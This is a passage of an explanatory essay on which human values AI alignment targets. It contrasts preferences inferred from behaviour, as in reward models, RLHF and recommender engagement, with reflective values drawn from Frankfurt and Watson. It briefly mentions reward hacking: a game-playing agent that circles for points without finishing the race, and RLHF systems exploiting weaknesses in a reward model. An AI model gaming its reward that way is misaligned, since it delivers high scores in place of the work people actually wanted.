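# Whose values count in AI alignment: behavioural preferences versus reflective and relational values

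## How do AI systems learn what people want?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides this work into two parts. The technical part is getting values or principles into a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is deciding which ones to put in.

Developers mostly rely on evidence about what people do. They tune a video feed on what its users watch, and a chatbot on which of two answers a rater picks. A *behavioural preference* is a ranking of options inferred from such evidence. Many philosophers think a person's values are more fundamental than these preferences. Some think values are found in what people endorse when they consider who they want to be (*reflective values*), and others in what people's relationships with one another call for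 (*relational values*).

Suppose a woman called Ana scrolls through short videos in bed most nights, with a book in reach, and most mornings wishes she had read instead. She is also quarrelling with her brother, and one evening she describes the quarrel to an AI assistant and asks for help. Judging by her behaviour, she wants more videos, and probably an answer about her brother that she will enjoy reading. Judging by what she endorses, she wants to be someone who reads at night, and she may want to be told if she is in the wrong. Her relationship with her brother may call for something else, such as a fair hearing for his side, whether or not she has thought of it. These three accounts of what Ana wants can agree, but when they conflict, an AI system that learns from her has to learn from one of them or from some mixture.

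### Reading preferences off choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". A preference ranks X against Y for a particular person, without settling whether either is good. For example, Ana can prefer one video to another and think both are a waste of time.

Economists once explained choices by saying that people preferred whatever gave them more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should confine themselves to how people rank their options. John Hicks and Roy Allen developed this argument in the 1930s, though they still thought of a preference as something in the mind. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to the mind. Economists call a preference defined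 this way a *revealed preference*.

The simplest rule for inferring preferences from choices ranks X at least as high as Y for a person who picks X from a set of options that also contains Y. If Ana opens the video app with the book beside her, scrolling ranks at least as high as reading. The method also needs her choices to be consistent. A standard condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out picking X over Y on one occasion and Y over X on another when both are available each time. Ana violates this condition within the week because she scrolls on some nights and reads on others.

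According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists never fully accepted Samuelson's view, and debate continues over whether preferences are states of mind or only summaries of choice patterns. The second reading is convenient for engineers because server logs record choices.

### The noisy-choice formula

Machine learning took over the economists' approach and added an allowance for inconsistency. The most common version, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution in physics:

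P(c) ∝ exp(β·U(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, and U(c) is the utility of that choice, a number for how strongly the person favours it (or the expected utility, if outcomes are uncertain). The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the probability that the person picks the best option approaches 1.

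Suppose scrolling has a utility of 2 for Ana, reading has a utility of 1, and β is 1. The probability that she scrolls is then exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is 73%. She would scroll on about 22 of 30 nights. If β were 3, the probability would be 95%.

To learn what a person wants, a system does the same calculation in reverse. If the person chose scrolling 73% of the time and reading 27% of the time, the system takes the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.73/0.27), and infers that the utility of scrolling is about 1 higher than that of reading.

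The engineer can recover only the gap between the utilities from the record, because utilities of 102 and 101 would produce the same behaviour as 2 and 1. Even the gap depends on β, since a gap of 0.5 with β at 2 also gives 73%, so the engineer has to assume a value for β. The formula also treats the nights on which Ana picks up the book as noise, occasions when she failed to choose what she likes best, whereas Ana would say she failed on the other nights.

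### Reward models

The same formula underlies the training of chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. A scoring rule for a good backflip is hard to write, but people can easily tell which of two attempts looks better. So the researchers showed people pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a neural network to score the behaviour in the clips, so that a larger gap between two clips' scores meant a higher chance that a person would pick the higher-scoring one. They compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. They also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make some mistakes however easy the comparison. About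 an hour of feedback was enough to teach the backflip.

The fitted network is a *reward model*: a learned function that scores a system's outputs by how much people are predicted to prefer them. For a language model, the procedure starts with a prompt and two or more candidate answers. A person picks the better one. Engineers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that puts out a single number, and train it until the answers people picked tend to get the higher numbers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the usual training objective for a single comparison:

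loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The r's are the two scores, and σ turns their difference into a probability, exactly as the noisy-choice formula does for two options when β = 1.

Say the prompt is Ana's message about her brother. One answer takes her side, the other asks how he might see it, and the rater picks the first. Suppose the untrained model scores the first answer 0.2 and the second 0.7. It then gives the rater's choice a probability of only 38%, for a loss of 0.97. Training pushes the first score up and the second down. Once the first score is 1 higher than the second, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. After many thousands of such comparisons, the model can score answers that nobody has rated. As with Ana's utilities, only the differences between scores matter. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,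 that adding the same amount to every score would leave the fit unchanged.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The standard method comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how InstructGPT was built from the language model GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors.

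1. The contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the system's answers to each prompt in a set of about 33,000. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers trained the reward model on these pairs.
3. The system answered further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the system to make high-scoring answers more likely.

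The third step includes a brake. In simplified form, the algorithm maximises

average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a statistical measure of how far the system's answers have drifted from those it gave before this stage, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, Liu and colleagues warn, the system may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. High scores and good answers are different things, since the reward model is only an estimate of what raters like.

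The raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and a reward model trained on some raters' choices predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the system to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

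RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it between training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics, and says it mostly teaches style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs of compared answers. Others have an AI model make some of the comparisons. Both approaches still treat the better answer as the one a judge would pick.

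### Recommenders

A recommender is a system that selects which videos, posts or products to show each user. The app records what Ana taps, how long she watches and what she skips, and typically doesn't ask her to compare anything. A model uses this record to estimate how likely she is to engage with each available video. The app shows her the likeliest ones and adds her reactions to the record. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that many research papers on recommenders assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding. This assumption applies the idea of revealed preference to taps instead of purchases.

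Chatbots can gather evidence in a similar way. Many have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Lambert also mentions less deliberate signals, such as how long someone keeps a page open and whether they repeat a question.

Ratings and clicks have opposite weaknesses as evidence of what Ana wants. Ratings come from a contractor who has instructions to follow and is trying to judge which of two answers is better, but who has never met Ana. The clicks are Ana's own, but she makes them late at night, half asleep, and doesn't intend them as judgements.

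### Whose values, and which target?

The question "whose values?" therefore has two meanings. The first is which people count, whether Ana, the contractors, the company that wrote their instructions, or the brother, who is not in the conversation and has the most to lose from bad advice. The second is which of one person's preferences or values count. A perfectly personalised feed, trained only on Ana, settles the first question but not the second.

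The best-known set of possible answers to the second question is Gabriel's list of six things an AI system might align with. If Ana tells her assistant, "Write my brother a message that ends this argument," it could write rather different messages depending on which of the six it aligns with.

| Target | What the system does | A message for Ana's brother |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | One that ends the argument, possibly by breaking off contact |
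| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | One that calms things down |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | One as sharp as those she usually sends |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | One she would send if she knew how he took the last one |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | One that leaves her better off, friendships and family included |
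| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | One that is also fair to him |

Gabriel finds a difficulty at every step. Literal obedience can produce unwanted results, as when King Midas was granted his golden touch, or when an artificial player of a boat-racing game circled endlessly for points without finishing the race. People's intentions can be misinformed or malicious, and their revealed preferences include preferences for things that harm them. To find informed preferences, a developer must correct the observed ones, which goes beyond learning from data, and a well-informed person may still want to hurt someone. Knowing people's interests does not settle how to weigh one person's good against another's; stealing may be in someone's interest, but that does not entitle them to do it. Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that people with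 different moral beliefs could accept as fair. One candidate he mentions is an ethic that puts human relationships first, which he connects with the *Ubuntu* tradition of sub-Saharan Africa and with feminist ethics of care.

This list has no separate entry for either of the deeper answers about Ana. Informed preferences are close to reflective values, but correcting Ana's factual errors and reasoning is different from asking which of her wants she endorses. Her relationship with her brother is covered only as part of her interests, or as one possible principle among the values.

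Alignment researchers seldom say what they mean by values or whose values they mean. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite at least one of four influential works, including the backflip and InstructGPT papers, and closely read the 94 that focused on values. Of these 94, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. Most (82%) used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% used principles.

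These figures come from a sample that stops in 2024. All four starting papers use human comparisons of outputs, so the works that cite them were likely to rely on preferences. The annotators also found some questions hard to answer: they agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined values at all. Because most answers to the second question were "no", chance alone would produce almost as much agreement. I would not rely on the exact 79%, but the pattern is too lopsided for a few disputed papers to overturn.

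Some researchers probably use preferences in place of values for convenience, since preferences are easier to collect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the stronger position, which they call *preferentism*, that preferences adequately represent human values and that developers should align AI by satisfying them.

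## Can behaviour alone show what a person values?

A company that recorded everything Ana did and could predict her next tap perfectly might still not know whether she wants to be scrolling.

### One habit, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result of this kind. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what someone does and works backwards to what the person is after. They split the person into two parts. The reward function, R, scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those scores into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. The behaviour itself is the policy, π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. So:

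p(R) = π

The machine observes π and has to find both p and R. That is like hearing that two numbers add up to ten and having to name them. Here are four ways to explain why Ana scrolls on a night when she is tired:

| | What she wants | How she acts on it | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Scrolling 1, reading 0 | Picks the higher score | More videos |
| Minimiser | Scrolling −1, reading 0 | Picks the lower score | Losing her phone |
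| Creature of habit | Everything 0 | Scrolls, whatever the scores | Nothing, since she has no wants |
| Ana's own account | Scrolling 1, reading 2 | Picks the lower score when tired | A reason to put the phone down |

Ana reads on nights when she is rested, and each explanation of her behaviour can be adjusted to fit this. For example, she may be a maximiser whose scores for her options change with the situation, or she may act from habit and have a second habit for rested nights.

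More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows π in full. Ana's complaints the next morning would not help either, because complaining is behaviour and so is already part of π. If she is a creature of habit, the complaints can be explained as habit too.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The first three explanations are close to that minimum because they add only a line or two to the policy, such as "do this whatever you want". Ana's own account is longer because it has to specify when tiredness distorts her choices,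 and by how much.

Simplicity also can't distinguish Ana's account from its exact opposite. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. In this reversed account, Ana prefers scrolling, does what she prefers when she is tired, and acts against her preference on the nights when she reads.

The proofs in this argument hold for programming languages that can briefly express operations like "take the negative", as ordinary languages can. But Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a realistic account of a person is longer than the silly ones. In support, they point to how many biases people have and how much observers disagree about them.

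People do infer each other's preferences from behaviour all the time. A friend who watched Ana for a week would soon work out that she'd rather be reading. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. These *normative assumptions* are beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the research agenda Armstrong later built on this idea, in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions.

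Another approach is to examine how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and must call or fold against Bob. If she wants money, she calls because her cards make her the likely winner. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she calls because his confident manner suggests that he has the better hand. Her action is the same under these opposite motives, but her reasoning differs. Someone who could read that reasoning like a computer program could tell the motives apart if the program's labels meant what they seemed to mean, but brains have no such labels.

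Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, an approach called resource rationality. Ana's scrolling then looks like what a tired person does when planning takes a lot of effort, and a decision she makes after long thought counts for more than one she makes at midnight. They think this may avoid the problem. The approach rules out the minimiser by assuming that people are trying to get what they want, which is a normative assumption, though a very mild one. Favouring explanations that are quick to compute would not be enough, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the silly explanations pass that test too.

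### A session in numbers

Even someone who assumes that Ana is broadly sensible can misread her. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

Their mathematical model gives each user an impulsive side and a deliberate side. Each video is worth v to Ana's deliberate side for as long as she is still getting something out of the session. It also takes time that she could have spent on her book, which is worth W. After each video there is a probability q that her deliberate side still wants more. There is also a probability p that the video hooks her impulsive side, in which case she watches the next one whether or not her deliberate side wants to. Kleinberg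 and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the videos. On average:

videos watched = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − W·p/(1−p)

Let v be 2, W be 1 and q be 0.9. Ana's deliberate side wants ten videos on average and gains 1 from each. Let p be 0.8. She watches her ten videos, for a gain of 10, and has had enough. But each video has an 80% chance of leading her to watch another, so she watches four more on average, and each of these reduces her benefit by 1. In total, she watches 14 videos on average, for a net benefit of 6.

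If the company makes the videos more moreish and changes nothing else, this happens:

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) |

Engagement doubles while the benefit falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, whatever the numbers, when only moreishness varies, the level that keeps people watching longest always leaves them with no net benefit. If the app is slightly more moreish than that, Ana's deliberate side sees that a visit will do her more harm than good, and she quits. The company sees engagement climb steadily until one of its keenest users deletes the app.

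The company in this model wants to benefit Ana and takes longer sessions as a sign that it is succeeding, which would be right if p were zero. The company cannot find its mistake in the session records. If it had instead improved the videos so that none of them hooked her and q rose to about 0.93, she would still watch 14 videos on average, but her benefit would be 14 rather than 6.

Moreishness isn't always bad. If the more moreish videos are also sufficiently more worthwhile, engagement and benefit rise together at first and then diverge.

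A defender of behavioural evidence can reply that the company is watching the wrong behaviour. In the model, Ana's deliberate side decides whether to open the app at all. Rearranging the two formulas gives

net benefit = videos watched × (W* − W)

where W* is how good the alternative would have to be for her to leave the app closed. With the moreish videos W* is about 1.43, and with the improved ones it is 2. So a company that knew what it took to keep Ana away could tell the two cases apart, even though her sessions are equally long.

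This reply is good, but it depends on Ana predicting her own sessions accurately and on someone measuring what else she could be doing. It also assumes that her decision to open the app is a better guide to what she wants than her decision to watch a fifteenth video. Kleinberg and colleagues start from the same assumption when they treat the deliberate side's preferences as the person's actual ones. They could hardly have inferred this from the data, since Ana makes both decisions.

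### What a ranking leaves out

So far the difficulty has been finding Ana's ranking of the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people always have such a ranking. They argue that people construct their preferences, often on the spot, from their reasons and values.

Suppose Ana has written two drafts of a message to her brother, one honest about how much he hurt her and one gentle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would model her decision in three stages. She first evaluates the drafts by each value separately, and finds the first more honest and the second kinder. She then weighs honesty against kindness as far as she can, and finally she acts. The record of her behaviour contains only the last stage. "Preferred" is a thin term that means only that one thing ranks above another, whereas words like "honest" and "kind" both describe a message and evaluate it.

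A person may also be unable to weigh their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. If the options were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a free plane ticket, would settle the choice, but it may well not. The noisy-choice formula cannot represent this. If Ana sends the honest draft half the time and the gentle one half the time, the formula assigns both drafts the same utility, even if she cannot compare them.

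Reward functions have a related weakness. They usually add up scores for separate moments, but some things people care about do not divide into moments. Whether Ana is right to tell her mother about the quarrel may depend on what she promised her brother in the spring. An engineer can score whole histories instead, but the method then becomes so flexible that it could give a score of 1 to exactly what Ana did and 0 to everything else, which brings back the maximiser from the table of four explanations.

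Preferentists can answer much of this. Instead of a single number, they can give each option a range or a separate score for each value, and they can leave some pairs of options unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend such methods themselves. Incompleteness is therefore more a problem for utility functions than for preferences as such.

If critics object that preferences are constructed, economists can reply that they never meant to explain where preferences come from. A preference ranking summarises whatever affects a choice, and that summary is often enough to predict choices among familiar options.

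A person's past choices are a less useful guide to what they want in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. Suppose Ana sends her brother a gentle message instead of an honest one because he is ill that week. Another woman in her position does the same because she dreads arguments. Both rank the gentle message above the honest one, but once their brothers recover, Ana would want to send the honest message and the other woman would not. An assistant that knows only the ranking can't tell the two women apart, so it will get one of them wrong.

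*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people construct their preferences partly in conversation with an AI system, so the system may be helping to create the preferences it then tries to satisfy.

### Values mixed with everything else

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences inferred from behaviour mix a person's values with impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and passing fads, and that a ranking of those preferences doesn't show which is which. Someone who puts career before relationships gets the same ranking whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Ana's scrolling might reflect curiosity, worry about her brother, or an app that many engineers have worked to make hard to put down. The paper adds that companies have learned to exploit this, since a choice they have manipulated still counts as a preference they have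 served.

To clean up the data, economists and philosophers have proposed leaving out choices that people make under distorting conditions, correcting preferences for bias and ignorance, and consulting people's preferences about their own preferences. Edelman and colleagues answer that each proposal relies on a judgement from outside the theory. Someone has to decide which conditions distort choices and how much information is enough, because a preference ranking doesn't determine either. Even choosing which comparisons to put to a person takes some idea of what matters. An interviewer who wants to know whether Ana values integrity has to know to ask about awkward truths.

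*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) raises a different objection: even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive social dysfunction. That may be a reason not to satisfy those preferences, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether behaviour reveals them.

### Two ways to defend preferences

The computer scientist Stuart Russell accepts that AI should serve human preferences, but he does not equate preferences with behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out his three principles for building machines: their only objective is to realise human preferences, they start out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

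On this view, behaviour is evidence of a person's preferences, as a cough is evidence of an illness. An AI system should therefore not try to maximise the behaviour itself, or assume that the same behaviour always reflects the same preference. What Ana says and writes is evidence too, along with what she taps. Her preferences can be about anything. She can prefer a life in which she reads, or one in which her brother trusts her, as easily as she can prefer one video to another. Reflective and relational values are then preferences with a particular content.

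Russell's view answers the cruder objections. If Ana scrolls compulsively, a machine designed on this view can in principle treat the scrolling as a sign of compulsion. Because the machine is uncertain about what she wants, it also has a reason to ask before it acts.

But uncertainty about Ana's preferences doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann. To learn anything from her behaviour, the machine also needs an assumption about how that behaviour depends on her preferences. If it starts without one, it will be as uncertain after a thousand nights as after the first. And if anything Ana cares about can be a preference, as Russell allows, then saying that AI should satisfy her preferences doesn't settle whether it should serve her wish for another video or her wish to be a reader. That question divides preferentists from their critics.

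The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends a much narrower notion of preference in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). She argues that economists can keep treating preferences as patterns in choice without making claims about the motives behind them. A standard objection is that choices also depend on beliefs. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make poor predictions about what Sam chooses to eat next.

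Thoma concedes that economists need to know something about people's beliefs, but only to describe the options. The descriptions should match what the person believes about the options and include any feature that would change the choice if the person thought it was present. Under this approach, Sam chose "what looks like avocado". Similarly, someone who drinks coffee on most days and tea before important meetings is not inconsistent, because "tea before a meeting" and "tea on a quiet day" are different options. Ana's week is also consistent once "scrolling when tired" and "scrolling when rested" are treated as separate options.

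Beck objects that this brings motives back under another name, because the meeting wouldn't change what someone drinks unless that person cared about staying calm. On this view, the features that belong in the description are exactly those that the person's motives respond to. Thoma's side could reply that an economist can see that meetings make a difference without knowing why, and that this seems enough for predicting what people drink.

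Thoma's method is not enough for an AI system that is supposed to help Ana. Thoma defends it as a method for economists, and one can accept all of it while denying that choices show what is worth giving people. In Ana's case, the method even removes the evidence of a problem. It treats her tired and rested choices as concerning different options, so they no longer conflict and no longer show that she scrolls against her own better judgement.

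### Which choices should count?

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a standard of welfare that is based only on choices and can handle inconsistent behaviour. Under this standard, a person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if they never choose y when x is available. Under weak assumptions these rankings contain no cycles, so an economist can use them to judge whether a change makes someone better off. According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the approach has the advantage of needing no unverifiable assumptions about what people really want.

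The standard never overrules a choice, so it often gives no answer. If Ana scrolls on 22 nights of the month and reads on 8, with both options open every night, she doesn't unambiguously choose either. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge this limitation and allow for "principled refinements". The obvious one is to leave out choices made under distorting conditions.

Suppose Ana went to bed after midnight on all 22 nights she scrolled and before eleven on all 8 nights she read. An economist who thinks exhaustion distorts choice drops the 22 late nights. In the remaining 8 she never scrolls when she could read, so he concludes that she unambiguously prefers reading. A second economist learns that her book club met on the morning after each of those 8 nights, decides that she was reading under social pressure, and drops them instead. He concludes that she unambiguously prefers scrolling. Both applied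 the same rule to the same month, so the result depends entirely on whether tiredness or the book club distorted her choices more, and the record of her choices doesn't show which.

Edelman and colleagues are right that the repair needs a norm, but some cases need a more contentious norm than others. To disregard Sam's spoonful of wasabi, an economist needs only the principle that choices are poor evidence of what people want when they rest on a mistake about what is on the spoon. Nearly everyone accepts this principle, and whether Sam made such a mistake is a question of fact. Disregarding a choice because the person was tired is more contentious. Research on sleep might show that people choose differently after midnight, but it could not show that Ana's rested choice reflects what she values and her tired one does not.

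The norm can come from Ana herself. If someone asks her which nights to count and she says the early ones, the economist who drops the late nights is following her judgement instead of imposing one. This lets one sentence from Ana outweigh 22 nights of scrolling, and we can't justify that from a record of her choices alone. Anyone who thinks her sentence should count for more has already accepted that her considered view of what she wants has special authority.

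The critics also need norms. Edelman and colleagues want to replace rankings with representations that separate values from cravings and fads, and someone has to decide which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to any method that starts from what people do, including what they say in an interview, so it gives no reason to prefer the critics' methods to the preferentists'. It is a problem for engineers who hope to infer people's values from their behaviour without making any value judgements themselves.

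### What language models assume

A system that learns from examples needs assumptions to generalise beyond them, whether or not anyone chose those assumptions. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested which assumptions language models tend to make.

Suppose an assistant has seen Ana choose between two draft messages forty times, and each time she picked an honest, formal one over a kind, informal one. She may care about honesty, or she may just like a formal tone. We can test what the assistant has concluded by asking it to predict whether she will choose an honest, informal message or a kind, formal one.

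Ashkinaze and colleagues built their test on this plan. They paired 11 deep values from moral philosophy and psychology, such as justice, tradition and avoiding harm, with 20 contrasts that crowdworkers had rated as shallow, such as formal or informal address. Each example described a user choosing between two AI agents for a task in a field like healthcare, law or education. A model was given 5, 20 or 40 choices in which the value and the shallow feature always went together. It then had to predict which option the user would pick when the two were separated. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta each received 12,000 such questions.

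The models followed the deep value 30% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. Every model scored below 50%, from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Extra examples made practically no difference. In three of the five comparisons between a larger and a smaller model from the same family, the smaller one did better. Telling the models explicitly to follow the deep value raised the average only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they kept returning to surface features in their reasoning. Results also varied by value, with tradition at 51% and universalism at 42%.

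The descriptions were clear enough that people matched the options correctly in 98% of 210 trials when the researchers told them which value and feature each option stood for.

The 30% score measures the assumption a model brings to ambiguous evidence, and these models assumed that users cared about surface features. It doesn't measure accuracy, because the examples fit both explanations perfectly and so don't determine a right answer. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. It is unclear whether people would score higher, because the human checks told participants which value the user held or which one each option expressed, and never asked them to work out the user's value from a series of choices. The models did well when told which values were at stake, which suggests that they could recognise a value in an option but seldom used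 it to explain a pattern of choices.

The set-up is also a worst case, as Ashkinaze and colleagues say, because in ordinary life a value and a surface feature rarely go together every time. They gave the models examples in a prompt and did not train them on the choices, so the result doesn't show what a reward model would learn from thousands of ratings. All nine models came out between spring 2024 and spring 2025 and are now several generations old, so current assistants may score quite differently.

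## What makes a value reflective?

One sentence from Ana can outweigh 22 nights of scrolling only if her considered view has an authority that her other wants lack. Philosophers of free will have argued about the source of that authority since the early 1970s. They wanted to know when an action is fully a person's own and when the person is merely driven to it. Their answers depend on *self-relation*, the stance a person takes towards their own wants, so they also explain what makes a value reflective.

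### Three addicts

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson's anthology *Free Will*, 1982). He starts from *second-order desires*, which are desires about one's own desires. Ana's wish to read is a first-order desire because it is a wish to do something, while her wish to stop craving videos is second-order.

Some second-order desires reveal little about what a person stands for. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients better. He doesn't want to act on the craving and may even make sure that he can't. Frankfurt therefore concentrates on *second-order volitions*, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He considers them essential to being a person.

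Frankfurt then describes three addicts who have the same physical addiction and all take the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, but always loses. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to prevail. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade he would try to revive it. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, may also have conflicting desires and plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never asks which desire he wants to act on.

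On a tired night Ana could be like any of the three. She may scroll while wishing her desire to read were stronger. She may think videos are a fine way to end the day, and look for a better app whenever this one bores her. Or she may do whatever attracts her most and have no view about it. The app's record is the same in each case. To know her value, an observer would have to find out which desire she wants to act on. Her other behaviour offers clues, such as whether she sets a timer to lock the app at eleven, but even a contented scroller might set one because the light keeps her partner awake.

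Frankfurt does not restrict a person's grounds for a second-order volition. The volition need not be a moral judgement, and the person may form it carelessly. In Frankfurt's view, the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will simply because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

### Why should the higher desire count for more?

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objects that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If Ana wants a video, wants a book, and wants her desire for the book to prevail, she has three desires. She could be as indifferent to the third as the wanton is to the first two. She could also be indifferent to a third-order desire that supports the second-order one, or to a fourth-order desire that supports that.

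Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and argued that a person can end it without being arbitrary by making a decisive commitment. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work has decided that there is nothing more to ask. Watson answers that refusing to go up another level is still arbitrary unless the commitment itself is what matters. If it is, the levels are unnecessary, since Ana could commit herself directly to reading.

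In later essays Frankfurt said that the regress ends in satisfaction. Ana identifies with her wish to be a reader if she has considered it and has no interest in changing it. This seems a better reply, because having no interest in change doesn't require a further desire. But people can also lose interest in changing because they are exhausted or depressed, and it would be odd to count a wish as one of Ana's values for that reason.

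Watson instead separates valuing from desiring. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees anything good in doing it. More often, a person values what they want but wants it more than they think it is worth. Ana may think the videos are worth ten minutes but watch them for two hours.

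In Watson's account, a person's valuational system is the set of considerations that produce their judgements about what is best to do, all things considered. Their motivational system is whatever moves them to act. The two overlap a great deal, but they diverge on Ana's tired nights. Her values are the principles and ends she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good life.

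This account avoids the regress because it begins with judgements about what to do. Ana asks whether a book or the videos are the better use of her evening. If she decides on the book, she will also want her desire to read to prevail, but that second-order desire gets its authority from her judgement. She can question any of her values, but only by relying on other values, so if she rejected them all at once she would have no point of view from which to judge.

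An observer who follows Watson has to find out why Ana wants what she wants, and her complaints the next morning may not show it. Watson describes people who were brought up to avoid divorce at all costs and still recoil from it when they see no reason to stay married. Ana's regret may likewise be left over from parents who disapproved of screens. What she says while watching may also mislead, because a strong desire can temporarily affect a person's judgement. At midnight she may sincerely think one more video is worth watching, even if she disagreed at nine and will disagree again at breakfast. The observer would need to know what she thinks when calm, and whether she would still defend that view after noticing where the guilt came from. Behaviour has some bearing on this, because Watson would doubt that she valued reading at all if she never felt the slightest inclination to read.

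In a 1987 paper, Watson conceded that this account was too rationalistic, because people sometimes wholeheartedly embrace a course of action that they don't judge to be best. Ana might agree that novels are more worthwhile and still love her silly videos without regret. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson also points out that the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state has conditioned to approve of their own desires, could easily pass Frankfurt's test. He admits in a footnote that his own account has the same problem. Neither account includes any condition on how Ana came to approve of what she approves of.

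### The kind of person a desire would make one

Charles Taylor's *Responsibility for Self* (1976), in the same anthology, distinguishes two ways of evaluating desires. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* identifies it as the paper where Taylor first used the term *strong evaluation*.

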